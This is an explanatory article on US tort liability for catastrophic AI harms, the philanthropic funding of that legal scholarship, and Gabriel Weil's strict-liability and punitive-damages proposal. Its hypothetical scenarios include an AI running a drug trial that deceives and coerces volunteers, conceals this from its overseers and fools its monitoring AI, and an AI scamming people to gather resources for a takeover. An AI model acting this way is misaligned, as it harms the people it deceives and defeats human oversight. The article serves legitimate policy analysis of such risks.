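# Philanthropically funded legal research on tort liability for catastrophic AI harms

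## How tort law works and why very large harms strain it

Tort law lets people sue for money when someone wrongfully injures them, other than by breaking a contract. Much of it deals with car crashes and botched operations. Since 2023 a small group of legal scholars has asked whether tort law, together with insurance, could make frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) bear the risk of a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has supported several of these scholars, directly or through organisations it funds. The scholars disagree about the remedy but mostly start from the same standard account of what tort law does and where it fails.

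In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges made most of it, case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists three purposes for it: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish. Legal research on AI catastrophe is mostly about deterrence, because a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate.

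### What a plaintiff has to prove

The default form of tort liability is negligence, which requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must establish four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, and the breach caused that damage. Recognised damage usually means injury to body or property, and courts are much less willing to hear claims for lost revenue alone. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury.

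*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case to which these elements can be applied. Researchers at an AI company are testing a new model's capabilities and prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Duty would be easy to establish, because everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger. Damage would also be easy to establish. The parties would dispute whether the containment was reasonable, with both sides bringing experts and pointing to industry practice. They would also dispute whether better containment would have held the worm.

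If a criminal had written the worm with a publicly released model, the developer could also argue in its defence that the criminal caused the harm. Courts now tend to accept this defence only where the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. But foreseeability is open to interpretation, and some courts have rejected claims against gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, so states could well differ in how they treat AI developers.

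Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The rule classically applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when people do them carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner is liable even if the fence was good. Courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts typically decline to apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands. Training a frontier model is not currently on the list, but Weil, whose proposal is the best known in this literature, thinks it should be.

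Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for injuries from defective products, falls somewhere between the other two. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused an injury, but does not have to show carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines product liability as covering third parties as well as buyers, so a bystander can sue. In practice, deciding whether a product is defective often involves judging what was reasonable. One common test of a design weighs its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

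Courts have not settled whether software is a product, so product liability may not apply to AI. It also depends on a sale or similar distribution, as Ramakrishnan emphasises in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it would not cover harm done by a model that thieves stole from its developer or that the developer used only in-house. Some of the worst scenarios involve such models. Ramakrishnan and Weil agree on little else about which liability rule to choose, but both hold that negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current law.

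A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which is money meant to make up for the harm. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house owes its owner $3,000. The plaintiff may also receive punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, if the defendant's conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness, usually malicious or reckless. The US Constitution limits how large punitive damages can be in proportion to the compensation.

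Economists also justify damages above the harm as a correction for injurers who sometimes escape liability, for instance because nobody can trace the pollution to its source. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if a harm of size *h* leads to liability only with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q* restore the right incentive. A polluter held liable one time in four should pay four times the harm, regardless of how wicked its conduct was. Weil's proposal extends the same calculation to harms for which no victim could ever collect damages.

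### When several companies had a hand in it

An AI model can pass through several companies before it harms anyone. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asks whom the victim would sue if company A trains a large model, company B adapts it to a particular task, and company C sells the result, which causes harm.

Weil says all three companies could be liable. Under negligence, a court would ask whether A, B and C each took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a judge would first have to decide which of the three steps was abnormally dangerous, and the negligence rule would apply to any company whose step was not. In a product liability case, everyone in the commercial chain of distribution may be liable for a defect.

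States differ on how to divide damages among companies responsible for the same harm. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the companies, but no more than that amount in total. The company that paid can then sue the others for their shares, which lawyers call contribution. Under several liability, each company owes only the share that matches its fault.

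The difference matters when one of the defendants can't pay. Suppose C is a start-up with few assets. Under joint and several liability, A and B end up covering C's share, whereas under several liability the victim goes without it. Joint and several liability therefore gives a company like A, which will usually be the richest of the three, a reason to care whom it supplies.

### Liability as a price on harm to others

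The economic argument for tort liability starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people outside the transaction. When a developer sells a model and a customer uses it in a way that injures someone else, the price of the model does not reflect that injury, and neither party to the sale had to consider it. Making the developer pay for the injury turns it into a business cost, which the developer will then weigh like any other.

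Shavell's model makes this exact. Let a company spend *x* on care, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and let *h* be the harm. Society does best when total expected cost,

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

is as low as possible. Call the level of care that achieves this *x*\*. Under strict liability the company pays *x* for care and *h* whenever there is an accident, so its own expected cost is the same expression, and it chooses *x*\* out of self-interest. Negligence arrives at the same point by another route. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at *x*\*, the company meets the standard because doing so is cheaper than being liable.

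Under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also determine what *x*\* was and what the company actually did. The rules also lead to different amounts of activity. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides whether or how often to engage in the activity. Shavell adds that the same problem affects any decision that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care, such as decisions about research and development.

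Both results depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the company can actually pay *h*.

### When the bill is larger than the company

A defendant often cannot pay the full damages it could owe. Such a defendant is called judgment-proof, and the prospect of those damages does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the basic example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only $100 million. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

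A hypothetical example shows the problem at the scale that worries the AI scholars. A company can pay at most $50 billion, and a catastrophe from its model would cost $1 trillion. The company could spend $100 million on a precaution that would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%.

The precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $500 million to society. It is therefore cost-justified as Shavell (2000) defines the term in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*: it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so under strict liability the same reduction in risk saves it $25 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it.

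Negligence gives the company a somewhat stronger incentive to take the precaution. If a court would find that reasonable care required it, a company that takes it owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. The company therefore saves its entire expected liability, which is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. That is still only half of what the precaution costs. At these odds, the company would need about $100 billion to lose before the precaution was worth taking under negligence, and about $200 billion under strict liability. Shavell proved that, in general, the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, because due care eliminates liability, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Ramakrishnan bases part of the case for negligence on this result.

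The ranking is open to dispute. Shavell's proof treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to it, finds more care under strict liability when care costs money. This is presumably because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost its safety budget anyway, which makes safety spending slightly cheaper than it looks. In the example above, that discount is about $50,000 on $100 million, which is too small to change the result.

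Once the damage exceeds a company's assets, a larger disaster does not increase what the company has to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the first, so it will choose the second if that is more profitable.

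Companies in this position have a weak motive to buy insurance that would close the gap. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that the injurer would otherwise never bear. Insurers also limit how much cover they will sell. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest existing policies at around $10 billion. Filan calculated that this would cover about a thousand deaths at $10 million each, the figure US regulators use, and Weil thought that was the right order of magnitude.

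### The two gaps

The scholarship on catastrophic AI harm starts from two places where tort law seems to fail. The first is proof of fault, which is hard partly because AI systems are opaque. Even *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which opposes across-the-board strict liability, allows that it is hard at first sight to see how anyone could prove a defect in a network of billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the practices of frontier developers as often highly opaque too. A plaintiff who does not know what a developer did will struggle to show that it should have acted differently.

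Weil adds that courts judge breach narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. By analogy, a developer that ran all the usual tests before release would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Causation is a further obstacle. If the developer skipped a test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have prevented the injury, and perhaps nobody understands the model well enough to tell.

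Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is overblown. Courts judge human carelessness without knowing how the brain works, and they can judge a developer by its policies and release decisions. They also relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz*, a 1998 federal appeal, the court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could infer that the act caused it. This argument addresses the opacity of the models well, but it is weaker on the opacity of the companies because it relies on plaintiffs obtaining internal records. Ramakrishnan accepts that the extra cost and uncertainty of proving breach can shrink settlements and may keep some victims from suing.

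The other gap is payment, which better evidence would not fix. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. A worse disaster might leave no working courts, and extinction would leave no plaintiffs. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and would charge developers for them earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. The people who run an AI company would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful, but as Weil says, they don't feel it as the loss of eight billion people. Liability for the extinction itself adds no further reason, because with no court left to award damages, the $25 million that the company stood to save in the example falls to zero.

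## Who paid for the research

Much of the money for legal research on frontier AI has come from donors who worry that AI could cause human extinction. Open Philanthropy is the best documented of these donors. In 1986, decades before anyone funded this research, Shavell described the payment gap, in which injurers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly for Good Ventures, recommending grants that the foundation then paid, which is why both organisations' websites list the grant for Weil's research.

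In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The grants that matter for the liability debate were made before then, under the old name. The organisation explains in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it now works with many donors, but outsiders still took it to be an arm of Good Ventures. The old name also reflected an unusual openness. In the early years, staff published notes on nearly every conversation they had with experts, a practice they say "didn't scale well". The new website shows featured grants for each fund instead of one central database, which will make future grants harder to trace. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website, complains that the announcement left out Open Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that Tuna had formed a year earlier.

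### The grants

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | May 2017 | Fellows, research and meetings on AI governance |
| Legal Priorities Project (now LawAI) | $170,000 | June 2023 | General support |
| Touro College & University System | $19,783 | 2023 or 2024 | Weil's legal research on AI governance |
| Legal Priorities Project (now LawAI) | $75,000 | Paid in 2024 | Summer fellowship in law and AI |
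| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $600,000 | November 2024 | General support over three years |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $2,995,207 | February 2025 | General support, in two grants |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | $846,265 | By November 2025 | Building an academic field of AI law |

The smallest grant has the closest connection to liability. Open Philanthropy gave it to Touro, where Weil has been on the faculty since 2022, so it supplemented an existing job. Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* lists its uses as a research assistant, extra travel and other research expenses. The profile describes the grant as already received and dates Weil's summer 2023 fellowship to "last summer", so the grant was awarded in 2024 at the latest. Weil's main paper on tort law and catastrophic risk was already circulating by then, and the money could have arrived before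 or after the first draft.

The UCLA gift was almost eighty times as large and came about six years before the current debate. According to Open Philanthropy's announcement, *UCLA School of Law*, the professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to publish papers and hold workshops on the governance of advanced AI. Liability was not among the stated purposes. The gift was probably an early attempt to get law schools interested in AI governance at all, and Open Philanthropy later funded the Vista Institute with a similar aim.

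### LawAI and its donors

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) connects more of the liability scholars than any other organisation. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea for it to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. LawAI's founders set it up in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, and its tax filings still carry the name Legal Priorities Inc.

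The Legal Priorities Project's main early backer was the Future Fund, which had given it nearly $1.2 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed a few months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $260,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $130,000. Open Philanthropy then made the $170,000 grant, describing the project's work as strategic legal research meant to reduce existential risks from AI and biological threats. The entry *Legal Priorities Project* in Longterm Wiki's grant database dates this grant to June 2023. Open Philanthropy says its other grant, of $75,000, supported summer fellows who would work with the project's researchers on law and the risks of advanced AI.

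LawAI's revenue then rose from $963,314 in 2023 to $7,852,814 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which reproduces figures from the tax filings. Nearly all of the 2024 money was donations, and most of it is hard to trace to a donor. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a compilation of grants that funders reported to the tax authorities, lists $4,974,689 given through the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts that a donor pays into and later recommends grants from, and the public filing names the trust but not the donor. Another $245,000 came through Vanguard Charitable, which works the same way.

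Only two of the 2024 grants in Grantable's list can be traced to an original funder: $75,000 from Good Ventures and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Together they make up about 1% of that year's donations. Another $2.4 million or so does not appear in the list. The $170,000 grant from 2023 is also missing, so the list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy may or may not have provided some of the untraced money.

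LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the year's spending at $5.1 million and thanks foundations and individual donors without naming them. One donor, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists LawAI as a grantee in its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. LawAI says that donations keep it independent of commercial and political influence. Its accounts give some support to the claim of commercial independence, since it earned only $151,273 from services in 2024, less than 2% of its revenue, but they cannot establish political independence while the largest donor remains anonymous.

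Liability research is only a small part of the work this money funds. LawAI's US team lists three areas of work: liability and insurance law, the procedures of regulatory agencies, and the regulation of computing power. Other LawAI teams work on European law and on designing AI systems that obey the law.

### How Weil came to the subject

Weil was an environmental lawyer who taught torts and had worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes a loose affiliation with effective altruism and the rationalist community, overlapping groups where worry about AI is common. Weil had known about the risk from AI for more than a decade but saw it as a technical problem for others to solve.

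In the summer of 2023, Weil joined a fellowship called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). Weil was the only lawyer among about 15 to 20 fellows, most of whom came from the social sciences and philosophy. Each fellow had a mentor in AI safety, and the group spent the second half of the summer working together in Prague.

Weil told Touro that some non-lawyers were already discussing liability for AI risk but were "totally failing to engage with existing tort law doctrine". A torts teacher could fill that gap fairly easily. The economics was also familiar, because a carbon tax makes a company pay for harm it causes others. Weil told AXRP that much of the paper criticises tort law in general and could in principle have been written without mentioning AI.

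Weil later joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, in January 2025, according to the center's *Gabriel Weil*. A notice for a 2026 talk at Harvard College also lists Weil as a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI and a board member of Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS).

### Who is connected to the money

Of the main authors on liability, only Weil has a recorded Open Philanthropy grant for his own research.

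Several others have a connection through LawAI. Mackenzie Arnold, who has written on liability with Weil, is its director of US policy. Peter Salib is a visiting senior fellow, and Noam Kolt, Kevin Frazier, Anat Lior, Chinmayi Sharma and Yonathan Arbel are research affiliates with posts at universities. The fellow and affiliate titles don't show whether LawAI pays the people who hold them. Its 2024 tax filing lists eight officers and key employees, and none of these academics is among them, but a modest stipend would not appear there.

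Markus Anderljung works at GovAI, a research organisation that has received much more money from Open Philanthropy than LawAI is known to have received. With van der Merwe and Ramakrishnan, Anderljung argued that tort law should play a supporting role to regulation, the position that Weil opposes. The GovAI grants in the table did not pay for that article, because Weil had already published a reply to it by August 2024, before Open Philanthropy made any of them. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* describes the 2025 money as general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, and Open Philanthropy lists the same sum. The evidence for the 2024 grant is a little weaker, because Longterm Wiki marks its entry as having failed a source check. Earlier general support could have covered some of Anderljung's time, but that would not mean Open Philanthropy commissioned the article.

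Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, has no known funding link but many personal ones. Ramakrishnan wrote a paper on law-following AI with three members of LawAI's staff. The acknowledgments in Ramakrishnan's 2026 article thank Weil, Salib, and Helen Toner, who had investigated the UCLA gift for Open Philanthropy in 2017. These people evidently know each other and read each other's drafts, as academics in a small field do, but the acknowledgments are not evidence that anyone paid for the work.

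### Does the money steer the research?

One reason for concern is that the field has so few donors. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a largely machine-written wiki, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies about 55% of all funding for AI safety. Elsewhere the same page gives the figure as 60% of external funding, so the number is rough, but few people in the field would dispute that one funder dominates it. Such a funder can influence which questions researchers study without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Young scholars notice which questions attract fellowships, and they may choose to study extinction instead of, say, biased hiring software. If the same donor funds five experts, a legislator who consults them may mistake their shared concern for independent agreement.

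Some donors are also open about funding this work partly to influence the law. Founders Pledge recommends the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) partly because people LawAI trained have moved into influential positions and because it has guided legislators. LawAI says it has drafted model legislation and briefed legislative staff. None of this is improper, and think tanks of every persuasion do the same.

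The people connected to this money disagree with one another, often in public. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) criticized the position taken by Anderljung and two others, and LawAI republished the criticism on its website. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) disagreed with Frazier, who favoured a federal moratorium on state AI regulation and thought it too early to rely on existing tort law. LawAI lists both Weil and Frazier on its team page. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on a draft report about frontier AI in California, Weil and Arnold (2025) stated that the opinions were theirs and not LawAI's.

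The disagreement among funded scholars is good evidence that nobody enforces a party line on remedies, but weaker evidence that funding doesn't influence the choice of subject. Weil and Anderljung disagree about whether courts or regulators should take the lead, but both start from the view that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe and that the law should do more about it. Ramakrishnan, who considers regulation before harm occurs urgent, shares that view and has no known grant, so a scholar can evidently reach it without one. Frazier is the hardest case for the critics to explain, because a funder trying to buy support for stricter AI law would hardly have wanted an argument for blocking the states from passing it.

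Defenders can also point out that industry funds scholarship and has far more to spend. LawAI's annual report cites reports that Meta offered a single AI researcher a package worth €190 million, enough to cover LawAI's 2025 budget for more than thirty years. Donors have also funded law and economics, the school of thought behind most of this work. Weil told AXRP that the people who fund it tend to have right-wing political goals, and Shavell has long directed a Harvard centre named after one conservative funder, the John M. Olin Foundation. The comparison makes AI philanthropy look less unusual, but it doesn't show that donors have no effect. The success of law and economics in American law schools might suggest that donors do have an effect.

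Grant records list who received money, roughly when, and for what stated purpose. Weil was concerned about AI more than a decade before the grant, so the grant cannot have caused that concern. Open Philanthropy seems to have found someone who already shared its worries and made the work a little easier. Selecting researchers this way can tilt a field as effectively as persuading them, but measuring the effect would require knowing whom the funder turned down and what they would have written. It would also require guessing what Weil would have produced without the $19,783, though it would probably have been much the same paper, perhaps finished more slowly.

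The grant records are even less useful for tracing an effect on legislation, because a grant to a professor does not show that any lawmaker read the result. A bill's sponsor citing the work, or a scholar helping to write the bill, would be better evidence. Weil told AXRP about talking to some state legislators and, according to the Harvard notice, now consults regularly with legislators and other policymakers.

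## Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability and punitive damages

The proposal Weil has been putting to legislators comes from a January 2024 draft article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oregon Law Review is due to publish as "Closing the AI Accountability Gap". Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, and he wants courts to make developers pay damages for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

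Weil's proposal would require two main changes to American tort law. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI systems, and juries could award punitive damages against a company even if it had not been malicious or reckless. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance and would adjust several smaller rules that would otherwise interfere with the proposal.

### Treating AI development like blasting

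Weil proposes that judges classify training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as an abnormally dangerous activity. To decide which activities qualify, judges often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law published by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors.

Training a frontier model is clearly uncommon, since very few companies have the computing power for it. The dispute would be over whether it meets the Restatement's other requirement, a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. Weil thinks the evidence supports a finding that reasonable care is not enough, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. When a critic wrote that even Weil considered such a finding super unlikely, Weil replied by quoting his article.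 In the article, he acknowledges that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation", and that a judge who applied existing doctrine mechanically would probably not do it. He argues that judges who understood the risks should do it anyway, and that this would fit the purpose of the abnormally dangerous category.

Ignorance about how to make AI safe is also why Weil expects little from product liability. The strictest part of product liability covers manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from its intended design. Weil told AXRP that the AI equivalent would be shipping a model with the wrong weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is not what anyone is worried about. A plaintiff who challenges the design itself usually has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how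 to build a safe system, the plaintiff may have no alternative to identify.

Strict liability would still not cover some victims. Weil describes a near miss in which an AI system scams people online to gather resources for a takeover attempt, but its operators manage to shut it down. The victims have lost only money, and the Restatement's test concerns physical harm, so they might have to prove negligence instead.

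Foreseeability is another obstacle. A driver who carelessly cuts off another car is not liable when that car gets hit at an intersection two miles later, even though the delay put it there, because nobody could have foreseen the collision. Almost anyone can foresee that a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) might hurt someone, but almost no one can foresee exactly how. Courts already require only that the general type of harm be foreseeable, not the manner in which it occurs. Weil asks them to define the type broadly, but admits that the doctrine is "mushy" and that results would vary from case to case.

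Strict liability is the smaller of the two main changes for a court to adopt, and it has other supporters. In *'Strict liability'*, a recent article for a general audience, Desai argues that it would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI. Punitive damages are the more original part of Weil's proposal and the part that directly addresses extinction.

### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

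Weil's main example is a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The AI system running the trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It conceals this from its human overseers and fools the less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The volunteers suffer severe side effects and sue.

The system was misaligned, since nobody wanted it to behave this way, and it revealed this while doing fairly little harm. Perhaps its only goal was to finish this one trial. But the companies that built and used it presumably deployed it because they thought it would behave, so they could hardly have been confident that its misbehaviour would stop there. A system with larger goals might have cooperated until it could do far more damage.

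In Weil's example, a hundred volunteers each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion, or an expected harm of $2 billion. Punitive damages equal that expected harm, so each volunteer receives $20 million on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

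The general formula is in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), a post addressed to people who might help estimate its terms:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

- *S* is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the total expected harm, from the defendant's conduct, that would be too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
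- *CT* is the total compensable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- *EA* is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion and each volunteer's share of the compensable harm is one hundredth. The last term is 1 because the volunteers all suffered the same kind of injury, so the formula gives the $20 million.

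Elasticity measures how much the precautions that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by 10%, it is 0.2. To extend Weil's numbers, suppose half of a system's expected compensable harm comes from deceiving people, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary software faults, with an elasticity of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. A victim of deception would then receive five times as much in punitive damages per dollar of injury as a victim of a software fault.

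The formula uses only the relative elasticity, so elasticity affects how plaintiffs divide *N* but not the total. If every injury that a system could cause had an elasticity of 0.2, the ratio would be 1 and the defendant would still owe all of *N*. Weil describes a milder version in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of the article. In that version, punitive damages are available only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. A legislature would have to choose between the two versions.

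### The odds of a near miss

The $2 billion award matches the risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. Weil does not work through the case where it was uncertain, so the arithmetic here is not Weil's. If there was a 10% chance, when the companies deployed the clinical-trial system, that it would injure volunteers in this way, a $2 billion award has an expected cost of $200 million, and the companies pay for a tenth of the risk they took.

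Weil's formula, read literally, corrects for this. *CT* is the expected compensable harm, which is now 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each volunteer's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives a tenth of the $2 billion risk, or $200 million, and the total award is $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, equal to the risk. This is Shavell's rule of dividing the harm by the probability of liability, with the uninsurable risk in place of the harm.

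But Weil then says that *CT* should be fairly easy to estimate. Once a system's misalignment is discovered, its owners will presumably withdraw it, so a court need only work out how much compensable harm it "has actually done". The clinical-trial example also uses actual harm. On that reading, *CT* is $10 million, the award is $2 billion, and the companies again pay for a tenth of the risk. The choice between expected and actual harm makes a tenfold difference in this case, and the difference grows as near misses become less likely.

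Expected harm is the right choice if the aim is deterrence, but it produces an award that many defendants could not pay. The $20 billion is about twice the limit of today's largest insurance policies, which Weil says is around $10 billion. The article assumed that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion. Weil told AXRP that the assumed ceiling should start low and rise when a company shows it can buy more cover. If a company proved that it could get a $100 billion policy, for instance, compensatory damages would deal with harms up to that size and only larger ones would count towards *N*. A very rich developer might also be able to pay $20 billion from its own assets. A start-up could not, so a lawsuit meant to solve the judgment-proof problem would run into the same problem.

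In his essay for Noema magazine, Weil gives a rule of thumb for how large a catastrophe punitive damages can cover. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover one 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm; if there are ten, they can cover one ten times as large. With insurable harm capped at $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. The clinical-trial system, with a 10% chance of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, would produce 50 near misses per catastrophe, so punitive damages could cover a loss of $500 billion, half the loss in the example.

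Extinction is much harder to cover. Weil says that a developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction should pay a millionth of the value that would be lost. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, and ignoring future generations, that is $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss was one in ten, the award after a near miss would have to be $800 billion.

Awards on this scale could still change how companies behave. A developer that expects to lose everything it owns if its system is caught deceiving people has a strong reason to prevent the deception. But it would still pay for much less than the full expected harm, and the gap is largest for the worst outcomes.

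### Fixing the small failures only

A developer could also respond by preventing the near misses and leaving the larger danger in place. Weil gave AXRP the example of a lab whose tests suggest that its new model is misaligned. The lab can cheaply train away the particular failure that the testers noticed, which would almost certainly not fix the underlying problem, or it can hold the model back, at much greater cost, until researchers have better tools. Weil hopes that liability would help the more cautious people in the lab prevail, because they could argue that caution was also better for profits.

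Whether a cheap fix for near misses would save a lab money depends on whether courts base *CT* on actual or expected harm. Suppose the fix halves the chance of a near miss, from 10% to 5%, but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If courts use actual harm, expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $100 million, so the lab saves $100 million by making its system look safer. If they use expected harm, *CT* also halves, the award in each case doubles to $40 billion, and expected punitive damages stay at $2 billion. Weil intended the second result. It no longer holds if the award exceeds what the lab can pay, or if the lab eliminates near misses altogether, because then nobody has grounds to sue.

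Weil concedes that near misses may be too rare and that companies may suppress only the small failures, but sees no strong reason to expect either. Weil thinks the scheme does not need many actual cases, because the expectation of a large award is enough if a statute makes the rule clear. Ideally, companies would be so careful that no court ever had to impose one. Filan replied that ten cases would be much better than one, since juries vary, and Weil agreed.

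The proposal's effect depends most on what developers expect. A developer that believes its model will either behave or succeed in taking over has little to fear from a lawsuit over a failed attempt. Nobody has good evidence on how often takeover attempts would fail before one succeeded. Weil told AXRP that he does not know what the curve of possible harms looks like. He has suggested pre-release approval, modeled on drug regulation, as a backstop if near misses turn out to be unlikely.

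### Can a jury put a number on *N*?

The arithmetic so far takes *N* as given. Weil suggests estimating it from particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it, and another the probability that the system would take it if it could. A 4% chance that the system could carry out some attack and a 5% chance that it would attempt the attack if able would give the 0.2% in the clinical-trial example. Multiplying each route's probability by its harm and adding the results gives a lower bound, because the testers may have missed some routes. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, as the sort of evaluators who could do this. The 2024 post invites technical researchers to work on the problem and offers to help them find funding.

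In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects the results to be ad hoc and highly variable. Trout also doubts that companies would learn much from them about which risks to reduce, and suspects that some would see a strong legal team as a safer investment than safety research. Trout would rather have the government charge developers in advance, at rates based on a survey of experts.

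Weil responds to the worry about variable awards by arguing that juries need only be right on average. They already put figures on pain and suffering with very little guidance, and a developer deciding whether to take a risk will care about the expected award. This argument holds only if the developer can pay the larger awards. If it can't, variation in awards weakens deterrence even when juries are unbiased. For example, if half of all juries would award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion, the average award would be $10 billion. But a company with $10 billion in assets would lose only $5.5 billion on average, because it couldn't pay more than it had.

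Weil also points out that regulators face the same problem. Any AI safety rule rests at least implicitly on an estimate of the risk, and a regulator must make that estimate before anything has gone wrong. The regulator must also know which precautions work. A jury has evidence from the particular way a particular system failed.

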